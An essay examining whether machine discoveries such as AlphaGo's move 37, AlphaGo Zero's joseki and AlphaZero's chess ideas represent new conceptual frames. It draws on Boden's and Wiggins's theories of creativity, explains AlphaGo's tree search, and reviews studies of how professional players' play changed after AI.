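# Machine-discovered concepts in games and mathematics as evidence of new conceptual frames

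## What would count as a new conceptual frame

Computer programs have found new moves in board games and new constructions in mathematics, but researchers disagree about what these finds show. One example is AlphaGo's move 37 in a famous game of Go, which observers first thought was a mistake. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at the AI company DeepMind, told MIT Technology Review that the move is an example of creativity. In the 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf calls it a straight-A student's answer to a question that the rules of Go had already defined.

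A conceptual frame is the vocabulary, permitted operations and standards of success that someone uses to pose a problem and express its answers. Frame-breaking means replacing or extending a frame, rather than finding a better answer inside it.

Many of these systems contain a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that training adjusts rather than on rules that a programmer writes. For each input, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs, and it currently does so mainly in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a meaningful direction in the activations. One might stand for "this text is in French", for example. A circuit is a set of connections through which features act on one another. Features and circuits also belong to a conceptual frame,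 which people supplied. Whether a machine could supply a different one depends on what counts as supplying a frame.

### Exploring a space and changing its rules

The usual starting point is the work of Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, describes a conceptual space as a culturally accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules, a style of painting or a national cuisine. A set of generative rules defines the space, much as English syntax defines the set of grammatical sentences, and most of these rules are usually implicit. Exploratory creativity moves through the space and finds out what is there, including places that nobody has visited. Transformational creativity alters or drops one of the rules, so that people can have ideas which the old rules made impossible. (Boden has a third kind, combinational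 creativity, which joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump.)

Her example of transformation is benzene. As long as chemists assumed that the carbon atoms in an organic molecule form an open string, no arrangement they considered could be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé replaced the string with a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry, and chemists spent many years exploring it.

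Boden values exploration, and holds that it makes up most of what even the most original artists and scientists do. In her view, Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring spaces that their own rare transformations had created. She also concedes that the line between exploration and transformation is not clear-cut. Any rule change, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental. Two people can therefore agree on everything a machine did and still disagree about whether it counts as transformation.

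Geraint Wiggins, a computer scientist, tried to make the distinction precise. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, builds it from four components:

- U, the universe, which contains every possible concept, whether complete or incomplete, concrete or abstract;
- R, the rules that pick out of U the members of a conceptual space, C;
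- T, the rules by which a particular creator traverses the space, getting from the concepts already in hand to new ones;
- E, the rules that say how valuable a concept is.

An exploratory system starts from an empty concept, applies T repeatedly, and keeps the results that E values. R and T have to be separate because people can share one without sharing the other. Wiggins compares an expert organist, who harmonises a chorale at sight in the manner of Bach, with a beginner who struggles through the same exercise. Both may know the same rules of harmony, but their techniques differ.

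The argument depends on the universe U, because it only makes sense to say that someone transformed a conceptual space C if C was smaller than U to begin with. If C were as large as U, exploration could in principle reach every concept, so transformation could not add any.

Transformation is then also a search. R and T are sets of sentences in some language, and a system can search that language for better sets, given a second layer of rules that determine which rule sets are well formed, how to get from one to the next and how good each one is. Wiggins's minimal test of value is that the new rules make it possible to reach at least one new concept that is valuable under the old E. Kekulé's ring passes this test, because it broke the rule about strings but chemists still judged it by their existing standard of whether the structure explained the chemical data.

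Boden argues that transformation differs from exploration even if it is exploration one level up. Exploration changes none of the initial rules of the space, while transformation changes some of them, even if fixed higher-order rules govern the change. This is compatible with Wiggins's view, because he describes the mechanism, which may well be the same in both cases, and she describes the effect on the space.

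Wiggins adds to Boden's version that a creator can change T and leave R alone. This may bring concepts within the creator's reach that it could never have found before, but the agreed space stays the same. For example, a program that improves at Go by playing against itself changes its technique but not the rules of the game. Wiggins points out that an exploratory discovery in a region that everyone else's technique missed can matter more than a change to R that adds a single concept to the space.

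### Four parts, and who supplied them

Wiggins's scheme lets us replace the question of whether a machine was creative with four narrower questions about who supplied what. The representation, which corresponds to R, is the form in which candidates must be written. It fixes the search space, the set of all candidates the system can express. The search procedure corresponds to T, and the evaluator, which scores candidates, corresponds to E.

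The fourth part is a description of the result in terms that someone can use again. It comes from the second layer and has no symbol among the components above. Wiggins argues that a creator who transforms a space must in some sense be aware of its own rules, because it has to be able to formulate them before it can search among alternatives. He classes a lucky result from unknowingly breaking a rule as serendipity rather than transformation.

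| Part | Wiggins | Benzene | A Go program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | R | carbon atoms in strings, later also in rings | legal moves on the board |
| Search procedure | T | the chemist's way of devising structures | the program's way of choosing which lines of play to examine |
| Evaluator | E | whether the structure explains the data | who wins the game |
| Description of the result | formulation of one's own rules | "carbon atoms can form a closed ring" | an account of what a move achieves and when to play it |

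Kekulé supplied a new representation and a description of it, and adopted his colleagues' evaluator. In the Go column, people supplied the representation and the evaluator, and the source of the rest varies by case. A conceptual frame includes both the representation (R) and the evaluator (E). This makes it somewhat broader than anything whose transformation Wiggins describes, because he leaves how new ideas change the standards of evaluation to later work.

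### Why the search space does not settle the matter

An obvious criterion is that a discovery breaks the existing conceptual frame only if it lies outside the search space. A Go program can play only legal moves, which are all inside its search space, so nothing it plays can meet this criterion.

This case is easy to judge because the space is narrow. Some systems search a much wider one. In FunSearch, for example, a language model writes short computer programs and a separate program scores what they produce. In the limiting case, a system's search space is the set of all programs. If a computer can produce a construction, such as a graph, a set of vectors or a molecule written as a list of atoms and bonds, then some program in that space prints it. The space therefore includes Kekulé's ring, which lay outside the space of carbon strings. For computable constructions, C is now as large as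 U, which is the situation in which Wiggins says that transformation loses its meaning. Nothing the system did could count as producing a new frame, however strange or fruitful it was. The same reasoning would disqualify people. Einstein's 1915 paper on general relativity is a finite string of characters, so it belongs to the set of all finite strings, but nobody concludes from this that Einstein was working inside an existing frame.

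The criterion is also too lenient, for the reason Boden gives. If a Go program plays on a board of 20 by 20 lines instead of the usual 19 by 19, every move on the extra lines lies outside the old space, even though no idea has changed.

A search space contains everything a system could write down, while a frame is the much smaller set of terms, operations and standards that people or systems work with. A new frame can appear without any change to the search space, just as a new word can enter a language without any change to the alphabet. Finding out whether a new frame has appeared requires looking at what happens to the discovery afterwards.

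Defining a conceptual space is a difficulty for Boden's theory generally, not only when it is applied to machines. The paper *The transformational creativity hypothesis* asks how such a space would have to be formally defined before anyone could experimentally test her claim that the highest creativity comes from transforming one.

### Better criteria

One sign of a new frame is that the discovery helps with problems other than the one that produced it. The benzene ring did this across a whole branch of chemistry. In a more recent example from Wolf's essay, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using CRISPR for gene editing when biologists already understood it as a bacterial immune system. A record that improves one number but doesn't help with other problems fails this criterion, however hard it was to achieve. Reuse takes time and depends on whether people pay attention,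 so a year or two without it is weak evidence against an idea. Boden recalls Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands.

A second criterion is that the discovery makes other results shorter to state. A new term that takes k symbols to define and saves s symbols per use shortens the text overall after m uses if m × s is greater than k. For example, "squarefree" describes a whole number that is not divisible by any square larger than 1. Between 1 and 1,000 there are 392 numbers that are not squarefree. The one-line definition replaces a list of all 392 and also covers numbers above 1,000. This criterion depends less on reputation than reuse does, but it does depend on the starting vocabulary, because the length of a statement depends on the language used to express it.

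A new frame should also change which questions people ask. *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity*, which extends Wiggins's framework, models a creator whose surprise at an artefact leads it to explore part of the design space it would otherwise have left alone. Wiggins attributes surprise to whoever receives a creative product, not to the system that made it. So it matters whose questions changed. If a program prints an odd construction and only the mathematicians who read it start to ask new questions, then the mathematicians did the reframing, with the program's output as a stimulus.

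The remaining criterion is that the system itself applies what it found to new cases. This is a working substitute for Wiggins's requirement of awareness, which is hard to check in a machine and would be strict even for people, since, as Boden notes, the rules of a style are mostly implicit. A painter, for example, can change a style without being able to say what changed. An evaluator can instead check whether the system uses a discovery on a later problem where its earlier methods would fail. If each run of the program starts from nothing, only people are reusing the discovery.

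A find may meet some of these criteria and not others. For example, its human readers may do all the work needed to meet the first three. In that case there is a new frame, and a machine had a part in its history, but only the fourth criterion bears on whether the machine has the concept.

### Accuracy without the concept

Measuring how often a system is right on examples it has not seen isn't enough to test the fourth criterion, as a case from number theory shows. The Möbius function, written μ(n), takes a whole number and returns one of three values. It is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise n is a product of distinct primes, and μ(n) is 1 if there is an even number of them and −1 if there is an odd number. For example, μ(15) = 1 because 15 = 3 × 5, μ(17) = −1 because 17 is prime, and μ(12) = 0 because 4 divides 12. The numbers with non-zero values are called squarefree.

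In *Machine Learning and Pure Mathematics*, Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, asks whether a neural network can learn the Möbius function from examples. He describes a first try whose output matches the function much better than chance. That success comes from a short rule that returns 0 if n is a multiple of 4 and otherwise picks 1 or −1 at random.

The arithmetic needs the share of whole numbers that are squarefree. One number in 4 is a multiple of 4, one in 9 is a multiple of 9, and so on through the squares of the primes. These conditions are independent, so the shares of numbers that escape each of them multiply:

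(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/25) × (1 − 1/49) × … = 6/π² ≈ 0.608

About 60.8% of whole numbers are therefore squarefree, and for the other 39.2% the value of μ is 0. Now apply the short rule to three groups of numbers:

- Multiples of 4 make up 25% of all numbers. The true value is 0 and the rule gives 0, so it is right every time. Contribution: 0.250.
- Squarefree numbers make up 60.8%. The true value is 1 or −1 and the rule picks one of the two at random, so it is right half the time. Contribution: 0.304.
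- The remaining 14.2% are numbers such as 9, 18 and 25, which are neither squarefree nor multiples of 4. The true value is 0 and the rule never gives 0 here. Contribution: 0.

The total is 0.554, so the rule is right about 55% of the time. Always answering 0 would be right 39% of the time, and picking one of the three values at random would be right 33% of the time. The rule beats both by a wide margin, yet it contains only the number 4 and nothing about squares in general.

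Adding more squares to the rule's list improves it, and the same arithmetic gives the results. The middle column of the table shows the rule's score for deciding only whether n is squarefree. The last column shows its score for predicting the value of μ(n), with the sign chosen at random wherever the rule does not return 0.

| Rule returns 0 for | Right about "squarefree or not" | Right about μ(n) |
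|---|---|---|
| multiples of 4 | 85.8% | 55.4% |
| multiples of 4 or 9 | 94.1% | 63.7% |
| multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 96.8% | 66.4% |
| multiples of 4, 9, 25 or 49 | 98.1% | 67.7% |
| every number that is not squarefree | 100% | 69.6% |

A rule that checks only for divisibility by 4, 9, 25 and 49 correctly decides whether a number is squarefree about 98% of the time. The first number it gets wrong is 121, which is 11². A pupil who has the concept gets 121 right without having seen it before, because the pupil can work out the next square. Ellenberg asks whether a machine has learned to detect squarefreeness if it learns to return 0 for multiples of p² one prime at a time, given enough examples for each. His slide lists an accuracy near 100% beside a "proportion of concept learned" of 0%.

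Reuse and extension distinguish a new frame from a good answer. A long enough list is as good as a concept for most purposes, but it allows neither, so it does not count as a new frame even if concepts come in degrees. The example also suggests that scoring only the cases where the shortcut and the concept disagree, such as 121 or 169, is a better test than average accuracy. Another test is to look inside the system and see whether it holds a list or a procedure for producing the next entry.

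### Discoveries behind a cutoff date

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test aimed directly at new frames, along with a ranking of kinds of creativity. According to Uzwyshyn's second-hand account, the ranking has three levels: interpolation, which stays within existing data; extrapolation, which goes beyond familiar patterns but keeps to the established rules; and invention, which creates new paradigms. Uzwyshyn puts move 37 at the second level.

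Hassabis draws the upper line in the same place. In a September 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), he says that AlphaGo invented strategies never seen before, and then asks whether an AI system could come up with a game as elegant and satisfying as Go. His answer at the time was no. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduces, he calls AlphaGo's play a novel idea and adds that there are further levels of creativity beyond it. In this ranking, extrapolation is close to Boden's exploration, and invention is close to her transformation.

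The test in the 2025 interview is to give a modern AI system a knowledge cutoff of 1901 and see whether it comes up with special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. In a February 2026 conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, published as *Fireside Chat* (IISc, 2026), Hassabis changed the cutoff to 1911 and the target to general relativity. He said that AI systems at the time could not pass this test and that one capable of passing was still a few years away.

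Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. If a model trained only on data from before relativity came up with the theory, the idea would be new only in the first sense. The result would be easy to grade, because physicists already know that relativity is a good frame and nobody would have to judge an unfamiliar one on its merits.

But the choice of year determines how much people have already supplied. Einstein stated the equivalence principle, the idea from which general relativity grew, in 1907, and in 1911 he published a calculation of how gravity bends light. A library that runs to the end of 1911 therefore contains the question and a piece of the new frame. The wording of the prompt can give away as much as the library does, since a request to reconcile gravitation with special relativity includes the question that Einstein had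 to find for himself.

A different standard avoids hindsight. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that makes an original prediction of a fundamentally new phenomenon, which a laboratory later confirms. The prediction could not have come from the training data, and the experiment would show objectively that it was correct. RAND offers this as evidence of some form of intelligence, and it is a good standard for that purpose, but it does not distinguish new frames from original predictions made within an existing one. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier, working entirely within Newton's mechanics, made an original prediction of where astronomers would find an unknown planet, and they found Neptune close to that position.

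### Wolf's straight-A student

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote his essay in response to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf had been an excellent student who could predict exam questions, but as a doctoral student he found that he was a mediocre researcher because he could not easily question what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are building the same kind of student. Benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath consist of very hard questions with closed answers that somebody already knows. He believes breakthroughs come from asking new questions or doubting what every textbook says, as Copernicus did. He calls what language models do "manifold filling", meaning that they fill the gaps between things people already know.

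Wolf's factual claim was about the models of early 2025, and later results can overturn it. His standard is more durable because he anticipated better results. He expected models to soon produce at least one formal proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and he said that this would not count either. He compared an Einstein-level breakthrough in Go to inventing the game's rules, and repeated the comparison to Fortune (2025). In mathematics, he thought such a breakthrough would be a connection between unrelated fields that opens a new area of research.

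His examples do not all set the same standard. The proposal to edit genes with CRISPR put a known mechanism to a new use, which in Boden's terms is closer to combination than to a change of rules. A machine could meet that standard without inventing anything like a game.

The Go standard requires more of the machine. Of the four parts, it must supply a representation, which here means the rules of the new game, and also an evaluator that can tell a compelling game from a dull one. When two programs play Go, the result shows which played better, but no such result shows whether Go is better than another game. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden (1998) expected that automating the evaluation of new ideas would be harder for AI than generating them, and inventing a game is a clear example of the harder task.

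In reply to Wolf, Siegler suggests in *Artificial Iconoclasts* that AI might need a foil. A reader in the discussion thread *The Einstein AI Model* (2025) thinks the right questions would arise on their own if a system ran its own simulations and physical experiments, because it would notice where reality differs from the textbook and investigate.

That reply deals with part of the problem of the evaluator, since the result of an experiment determines the score. It is less convincing about frames. Thirteen years after Neptune was discovered, Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. He assumed that undiscovered matter was pulling on Mercury and asked where it was. Astronomers looked for another planet for decades. In 1915, Einstein explained the motion with a different theory of gravity.

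## Records of play: AlphaGo's surprising moves and their adoption by professionals

Records of professional Go are unusually good evidence of what a machine added to human play. Databases hold decades of games, move by move, so researchers can compare AlphaGo's moves with those people played before and after it.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. A program has to choose which moves to examine and estimate who is ahead. AlphaGo learned to choose moves mostly from human games, and to estimate who is ahead mostly from games it played against itself.

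### How AlphaGo chooses a move

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. They built it in three stages.

1. They trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the move that a strong player had chosen. On positions it had not seen, it was right 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier program. They also trained a much cruder predictor, the rollout policy, which is right only 24.2% of the time but takes 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.
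2. A copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves in won games more likely and those in lost games less likely. The resulting network beat the original in more than 80% of their games.
3. They trained a value network to predict the winner from a position. When they used complete human games, the network memorised the outcomes: its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the two errors came out almost equal (0.226 and 0.234).

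During a game, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) puts these networks to work. It repeatedly extends the most promising lines of play and averages the values it finds there. Each simulation starts from the current position and works its way down the tree of moves examined so far. At every position *s* it follows the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a)

Q is the average result of all earlier simulations that went through the move, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

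u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the prior, the probability that the policy network from stage 1 assigns to the move. N is the number of times the search has visited the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The bonus is therefore proportional to the prior and shrinks with each visit. In the match against Fan Hui, c was 5.

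When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo's value network estimates the value of the position, and its rollout policy plays the game out to the end to get a result. AlphaGo averages the two with equal weights and uses the average to update Q for every move along the path. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits, because this choice is less sensitive to outliers than picking the move with the highest Q.

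AlphaGo took its priors from the network that imitates people. It played better with these than with priors from the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a diverse set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. The value network, however, gave better results when it was trained on self-play by the stronger network.

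They also measured how strong the program was without some of its parts, using the Elo scale, on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| With simple pattern rules instead of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

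Removing the human-trained policy network weakens AlphaGo more than removing either of the other two components. The program relied heavily on a model of what humans play, even though its own play shocked the Go world as inhuman.

### What happens to a move that nobody expects

The formula shows how the program can choose a move that people would not, even though human games supply the priors. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

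Suppose the search has visited a position 10,000 times. The favourite move has a prior of 0.3 and has received 5,000 of those visits. Another move has a prior of 0.0001 and has received none.

- Bonus of the rare move: 5 × 0.0001 × √10,000 / (1 + 0) = 0.05
- Bonus of the favourite: 5 × 0.3 × √10,000 / (1 + 5,000) ≈ 0.03

An untried move has no average yet, so the program assigns it a starting value. The search will try the rarer of these two moves once its assigned value is within 0.02 of the favourite's Q. Since Q runs from −1 to +1, a difference of 0.02 is one percentage point of winning chance.

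The total number of visits makes a large difference. If the favourite always receives half of them, the bonuses are as follows.

| Visits to the position | Bonus of the untried rare move | Bonus of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.294 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 100,000 | 0.158 | 0.009 |

The two bonuses are equal at about 6,000 visits. A low prior therefore delays a move but does not rule it out, provided the search spends long enough on the position. Several moves deeper in the tree, where a position may get only a hundred visits, the delay effectively rules the move out.

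After its first visit, the rare move's bonus halves to 0.025, which is less than the favourite's. From then on the search returns to it only if its measured value beats the favourite's by about 0.005, and it has to keep scoring well to end up with the most visits. (AlphaGo also rescales the policy network's probabilities before using them as priors, which this example leaves out.)

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one in Seoul. DeepMind had improved the networks since the match with Fan Hui, so AlphaGo may have used different constants in Seoul from those above.

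The 37th move of the second game was a shoulder hit. AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone diagonally next to a white one near the right edge, on the side facing the centre. A shoulder hit usually targets a stone on the third line from the edge, so the attacking stone lands on the fourth. Lee's stone was on the fourth line, so AlphaGo's landed on the fifth. Players traditionally considered this a bad exchange because the defender gets a wide strip of secure territory along the edge, while the attacker gets only influence over the centre.

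Michael Redmond, a professional commenting on the English broadcast, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it because he assumed it was in the wrong place. Fan Hui, a referee at the match, said he had never seen a human play such a move. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) recounts that commentators called it "beautiful" and "creative" once the shock had passed, and that Lee took 15 minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game.

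DeepMind's researchers found that the policy network gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. This is an estimate of how likely a human is to play there, from a network that learned from strong players on an internet server. It does not measure how good the move is, how often it occurs in professional games, or how likely AlphaGo was to play it.

Moves this improbable are also more common than they sound. With 36 stones on the board, there are about 325 empty points, and playing on most of them would serve no purpose. If 200 of them each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, a human plays one of the 200 in 2% of positions, or about twice in a game if the player makes 100 moves. Nearly all such moves are bad. Move 37 stood out because the search rated it highly despite its low prior.

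*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the move's high rating must have come from the value network, since the rollout policy imitates people. It also points out that training involved a good deal of randomness, so a second AlphaGo trained in the same way might not have played the move. The argument about the value network is plausible but not conclusive, because every rollout ends with a real result, and even humanlike play from that position could have shown that Black was doing well. AlphaGo stores separate averages for the value network and the rollouts for each move, so its log for that position would show where the high rating came from.

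Whether the move had precedents depends on what counts as the same move. The whole position was almost certainly new, but that is true of nearly any game by the 37th move. In a large database of professional games, 99% of opening sequences are new by move 21. The shoulder hit, however, was a standard technique with a name, and the commentators could say immediately, without needing a new term, that this one was odd because it was a line too high.

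Later engines have made move 37 look less exceptional. KataGo, an open-source program stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo, rates it as very good but not the only good choice. Its estimate of who is winning barely changes over move 37 and the next few moves, and it also rates Lee's reply as good. The position has no sharp tactics for a deep search to solve, so choosing the move depends on judging how useful the resulting shapes will be 50 or 100 moves later. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, but this can't be compared directly with AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000, because KataGo's network was trained to predict the choices of its own search and AlphaGo's was trained to predict human moves.

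People supplied the representation, the evaluator, the search algorithm and its priors. AlphaGo contributed a better estimate of what a known kind of move was worth in an unusual place. In Boden's terms, this is exploratory creativity. People also had to describe the move, since AlphaGo's output was a point on the board.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

Lee won the fourth game with a move that commentators found just as startling. At move 78 he wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre, where AlphaGo seemed comfortably ahead. The policy network had also given this move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at move 79. The value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% then, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

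The selection rule helps explain why AlphaGo did not anticipate the wedge. When it chose its earlier moves, the wedge lay further down the search tree, where positions receive few visits and a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 is almost never tried. The rule doesn't explain the mistake at move 79, because by then the wedge was on the board and AlphaGo was searching from that position, but its evaluation was wrong.

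AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee's move 78 both surprised experts and had the same estimated probability, and move 78 did more to decide its game. Yet few people would claim that Lee gave Go a new conceptual frame with move 78, rather than finding a brilliant tactic for one position. Surprise and rarity are therefore poor evidence that move 37 was more than a brilliant tactic. Whether players reused something from AlphaGo's games is better evidence.

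### Openings without human games

In 2017 DeepMind introduced its next program, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Its only inputs were the rules of Go and some symmetries of the board, as *truth from zero* (2017) describes. It started with random moves and learned entirely from self-play, though it still used a form of tree search. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

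DeepMind's researchers checked AlphaGo Zero's training games for joseki, the standard corner sequences. The program had discovered several that professionals use, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. It played some of them often for a while and then less often, and it eventually preferred variations that were new to professionals. Human beginners study ladders, which are zigzag chases, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

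The same happened in chess with AlphaZero, a more general version of the program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) plots how often, as training went on, AlphaZero's self-play included each human opening that occurs more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero arrived at all of these openings without seeing a human game.

The rediscoveries suggest that much of what Go and chess players had worked out over centuries reflects the games themselves and not only the players' habits. The sequences that AlphaGo Zero dropped may be mere habits, though a sequence isn't necessarily bad because a program stopped playing it against copies of itself. The researchers could count a joseki in the training games because people had already identified it, so counting doesn't reveal an organising idea that nobody has named.

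A common opening move puts a stone on the 4-4 point, where the fourth lines from two edges cross. Teachers used to advise against invading underneath it, at the 3-3 point, early in the game, because the invader gets a small corner and the defender gets a strong wall facing the centre. Later versions of AlphaGo often invaded early. Professionals took up the early invasion, and it is now routine even among amateurs, so it meets the test of reuse far more clearly than move 37 does. But players already knew the 3-3 invasion and only changed their view of when to play it, which means they now value the wall less than they used to.

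### Professional Go after 2016

Single examples can't show how widely play changed. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. They scored the quality of each move by comparing it with KataGo's choice in the same position. The score was 100 minus the difference between the two moves' estimated win rates. For example, if the estimates were 52% for KataGo's move and 49% for the player's, the score was 97.

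Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the database. The calculation used no AI. A game that first differed at move 10 scored 50, and one that first differed at move 15 scored 45.

Decision quality was nearly flat for 66 years, then climbed after 2016–2017. Novelty had been drifting downwards, as expected when a growing database leaves fewer sequences untried, and then jumped. The comparison holds each player's average level constant, so stronger newcomers don't explain the change.

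To connect the two trends, Shin and colleagues ran a regression that compares each game's novel move with all the other moves, before and after superhuman programs arrived. Adding up its coefficients gives the following differences in quality from ordinary moves before AI, in percentage points of win rate.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 |

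Novel moves improved by 1.11 percentage points and other moves by 0.60, which is the result behind the paper's title. Before AI, professionals' novel moves, which leave known sequences, were worse than their other moves by more than half a percentage point on average. After AI, they were still worse, but only by about 0.09 points. The gap has nearly closed, but this does not show that novelty now makes play better, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

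The novelty measure also counts sequences rather than ideas, and one borrowed idea can produce many new sequences. Suppose that players know ten ways to play in each of two corners, which makes 100 combinations. If they copy one new variation from a program and can use it in either corner, there are 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, 21 of them new to the record. Whoever plays one of the 21 gets credit for novelty, although the only new idea came from the program.

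Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. Before strong Go programs became publicly available in 2017, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best choice. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Professionals also played the program's first choice more often. They are not allowed to use a program during a match, so the improvement must come from what they had learned beforehand.

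Most of the improvement came from making fewer and smaller mistakes, such as moves that cut the chance of winning by ten percentage points or more. Younger players improved more than older ones, and less skilled professionals improved more than the best. This looks more like the effect of a very good tutor on a group of students than the effect of a new theory on a field, though a new theory can also work by removing mistakes.

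Both studies use an engine to rate moves, and the players had trained with similar engines, so part of the measured improvement could be players adopting the engines' style rather than playing better. Choi and colleagues partly address this by showing that better scores correlated with winning more games. Still, KataGo's win rates assume play at KataGo's strength for the rest of the game, and a human may not be able to exploit a small theoretical advantage.

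### AlphaZero's ideas in chess

The evidence for new ideas is thinner in chess. The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta treated AlphaZero's appearance as an outside shock and asked whether top players adopted its ideas. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), the player with the highest classical rating in history (Magnus Carlsen) did, and others "may have also done the same". They present this as the first causal evidence that AI working without human examples affects how people produce ideas. That is a large conclusion to base on one player, especially one who was also changing other parts of his preparation.

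Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted the abstract, lists the ideas he has seen come from AlphaZero. Advancing the pawn at the right-hand edge of the board (the h-pawn) is often better than players thought, and the pawn can be more dangerous in an attack once it is deep in the opponent's territory. Moving the queen into a corner is occasionally better than it looks. Some openings from the early 20th century are quite good. He thinks the total effect is small compared with that of the internet, which helped more good players emerge and let them play more games, and he doubts that Carlsen's unbeaten 2019 owed much to AlphaZero. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) also mentions the h-pawn, but calls the evidence of AlphaZero's influence anecdotal.

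Whatever the size of the effect, the items on Cowen's list are similar to the 3-3 invasion. Each is a claim that a move players could already name is worth more than they had believed.

Chess ratings are of little help here because they are relative. If everybody improves equally, nobody's rating changes. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, therefore looked at game results after neural-network engines spread among players in 2020. The estimated chances of a draw, a White win and a Black win shifted, but players' ranks did not reshuffle more than before, and the spread of ratings within groups of players did not generally widen. Treating each player after Covid as if they had a higher rating before it, with a bigger increase for weaker players, explains more than 90% of the shift in results. This is consistent with players at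 all levels learning from the new engines, but the pandemic also moved much of chess online during the same months, and more practice against more opponents would produce a similar shift.

### Moves or the reasons behind them

Two players may both invade at the 3-3 point on move 7, one because they have memorised that the program does this, and the other because they understand that the defender's wall is worth less than the textbooks claim. The second player can apply this understanding to other decisions about walls. Their game records are identical until they reach a position that the first player has not memorised, so these are the positions that help distinguish understanding from memorisation, as with 121 in the Möbius function example.

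Shin and colleagues tested several such cases. When they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the quality of the rest still rose after 2016. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, where hardly any position has occurred before, and for the reply to an opponent's first departure from the program's line, where memorised sequences stop. They then added 600,000 simulated AI moves to the database as if they had been played just before 2016, so that copied sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

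Together, these tests make pure memorisation very unlikely. The last is the weakest because, if each simulated game ran for 60 moves, 600,000 moves amount to only 10,000 games, a small sample of what professionals could have seen on their own computers. Ruling out memorisation also does not show that players grasped a principle. A player who has studied thousands of engine evaluations may develop a better feel for positions and play well in new ones without being able to explain why. That is still learning, but the tests cannot distinguish it from understanding an explicit idea.

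An earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), used about 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to early 2020 to separate two events by their timing. From March 2016, players could see AlphaGo's moves but had to guess their purpose. From October 2017, they could run Leela Zero, an open-source program that shows candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation of the game.

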